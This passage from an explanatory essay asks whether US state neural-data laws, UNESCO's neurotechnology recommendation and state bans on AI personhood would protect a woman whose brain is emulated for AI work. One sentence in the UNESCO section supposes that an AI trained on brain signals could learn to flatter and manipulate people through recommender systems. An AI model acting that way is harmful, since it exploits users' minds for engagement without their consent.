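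Engineers might also be tempted not to tell her that she is an emulation, to keep her reactions natural. A comment on the welfare essay calls this "a pretty awful thing to do", because she would take pain as a warning of damage to her body even though it protected nothing. She also couldn't consent to the work without knowing she was doing it.

### What the law would cover

In 2026, Pluribus News counted five US state laws regulating brain data, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware became the sixth state in September, when its governor signed a bill described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. The bill adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data from January 2027, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the "fun," amends state consumer privacy law* (2026).

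Some of these laws give living volunteers real protection. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) reports that Colorado and Montana require express consent before a business collects or uses neural data, and that people in those states and California can have their data deleted. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains that Connecticut generally requires consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary.

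The definitions fit an emulation badly. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws. The fifth is *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026).

| State | What the law covers | Obstacle to covering an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the activity of a consumer's nervous system | Software may not count as a nervous system |
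| Connecticut | Measurements of the activity of the central nervous system | Software may not count as a nervous system |
| Colorado | Measurements of nervous-system activity, if somebody uses or intends to use them for identification | Training an AI doesn't identify anyone |
| Montana | Measurements of nervous-system activity, and data associated with the activity of neurons or glia (the brain's other main cells) | The duties may apply only to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data |
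| Vermont | Each individual's neural data and brain activity | The law doesn't define "individual" or "neural data" |

An earlier version of Vermont's bill, which the House passed, defined its terms and would have banned most collection of neural data from brain–computer interfaces. The final law leaves out both the definitions and the ban, but an advisory council has to propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

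The California, Connecticut and Colorado definitions may also exclude the original scan, because they cover measurements of activity, and a map of a preserved brain records structure. A company could then hold everything it needed to emulate the woman without holding any neural data in the legal sense. If a court did treat the emulation as her data, her right to delete that data might include a right to end the emulation, even though the emulation might object.

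In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that uses broader terms. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding. Feinholz (2026), in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, explains that the draft covered data about the nervous system's structure and activity, as well as non-neural data from which someone could infer mental states. That wording could plausibly cover both the scan and recordings of the emulation, if they revealed something about the living woman.

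The recommendation's rules would help her too. A summary by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the UK says neurotechnology at work should be opt-in, with free and informed consent, and workers should be able to opt out at any time. Employers shouldn't use neural data for purposes workers haven't agreed to. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that countries should ban the use of neural data for manipulation in recommender systems. An AI that learned from brain signals how to flatter people might well break such a ban.

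An emulation might not be able to claim any of these rights for itself. AI Frontiers reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have barred AI from legal personhood. None of them is among the six states with neural-data laws. Tennessee's 2026 law, which FastDemocracy summarises, excludes "a software program" from its definition of "person", which on its face covers an emulated human being. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah define personhood by genetics, which wouldn't obviously help someone who no longer has a body. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the state bills and laws it surveyed requires lawmakers to reconsider as the science changes.

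Until the law changes, the woman's best protection would be a contract, signed before the scan, setting out what engineers may read, how much distress they may cause, and when they must stop. The biological woman could sue if they broke it. But if the scan had required her death, the only one left to complain might be a program that the law didn't recognise as a person.
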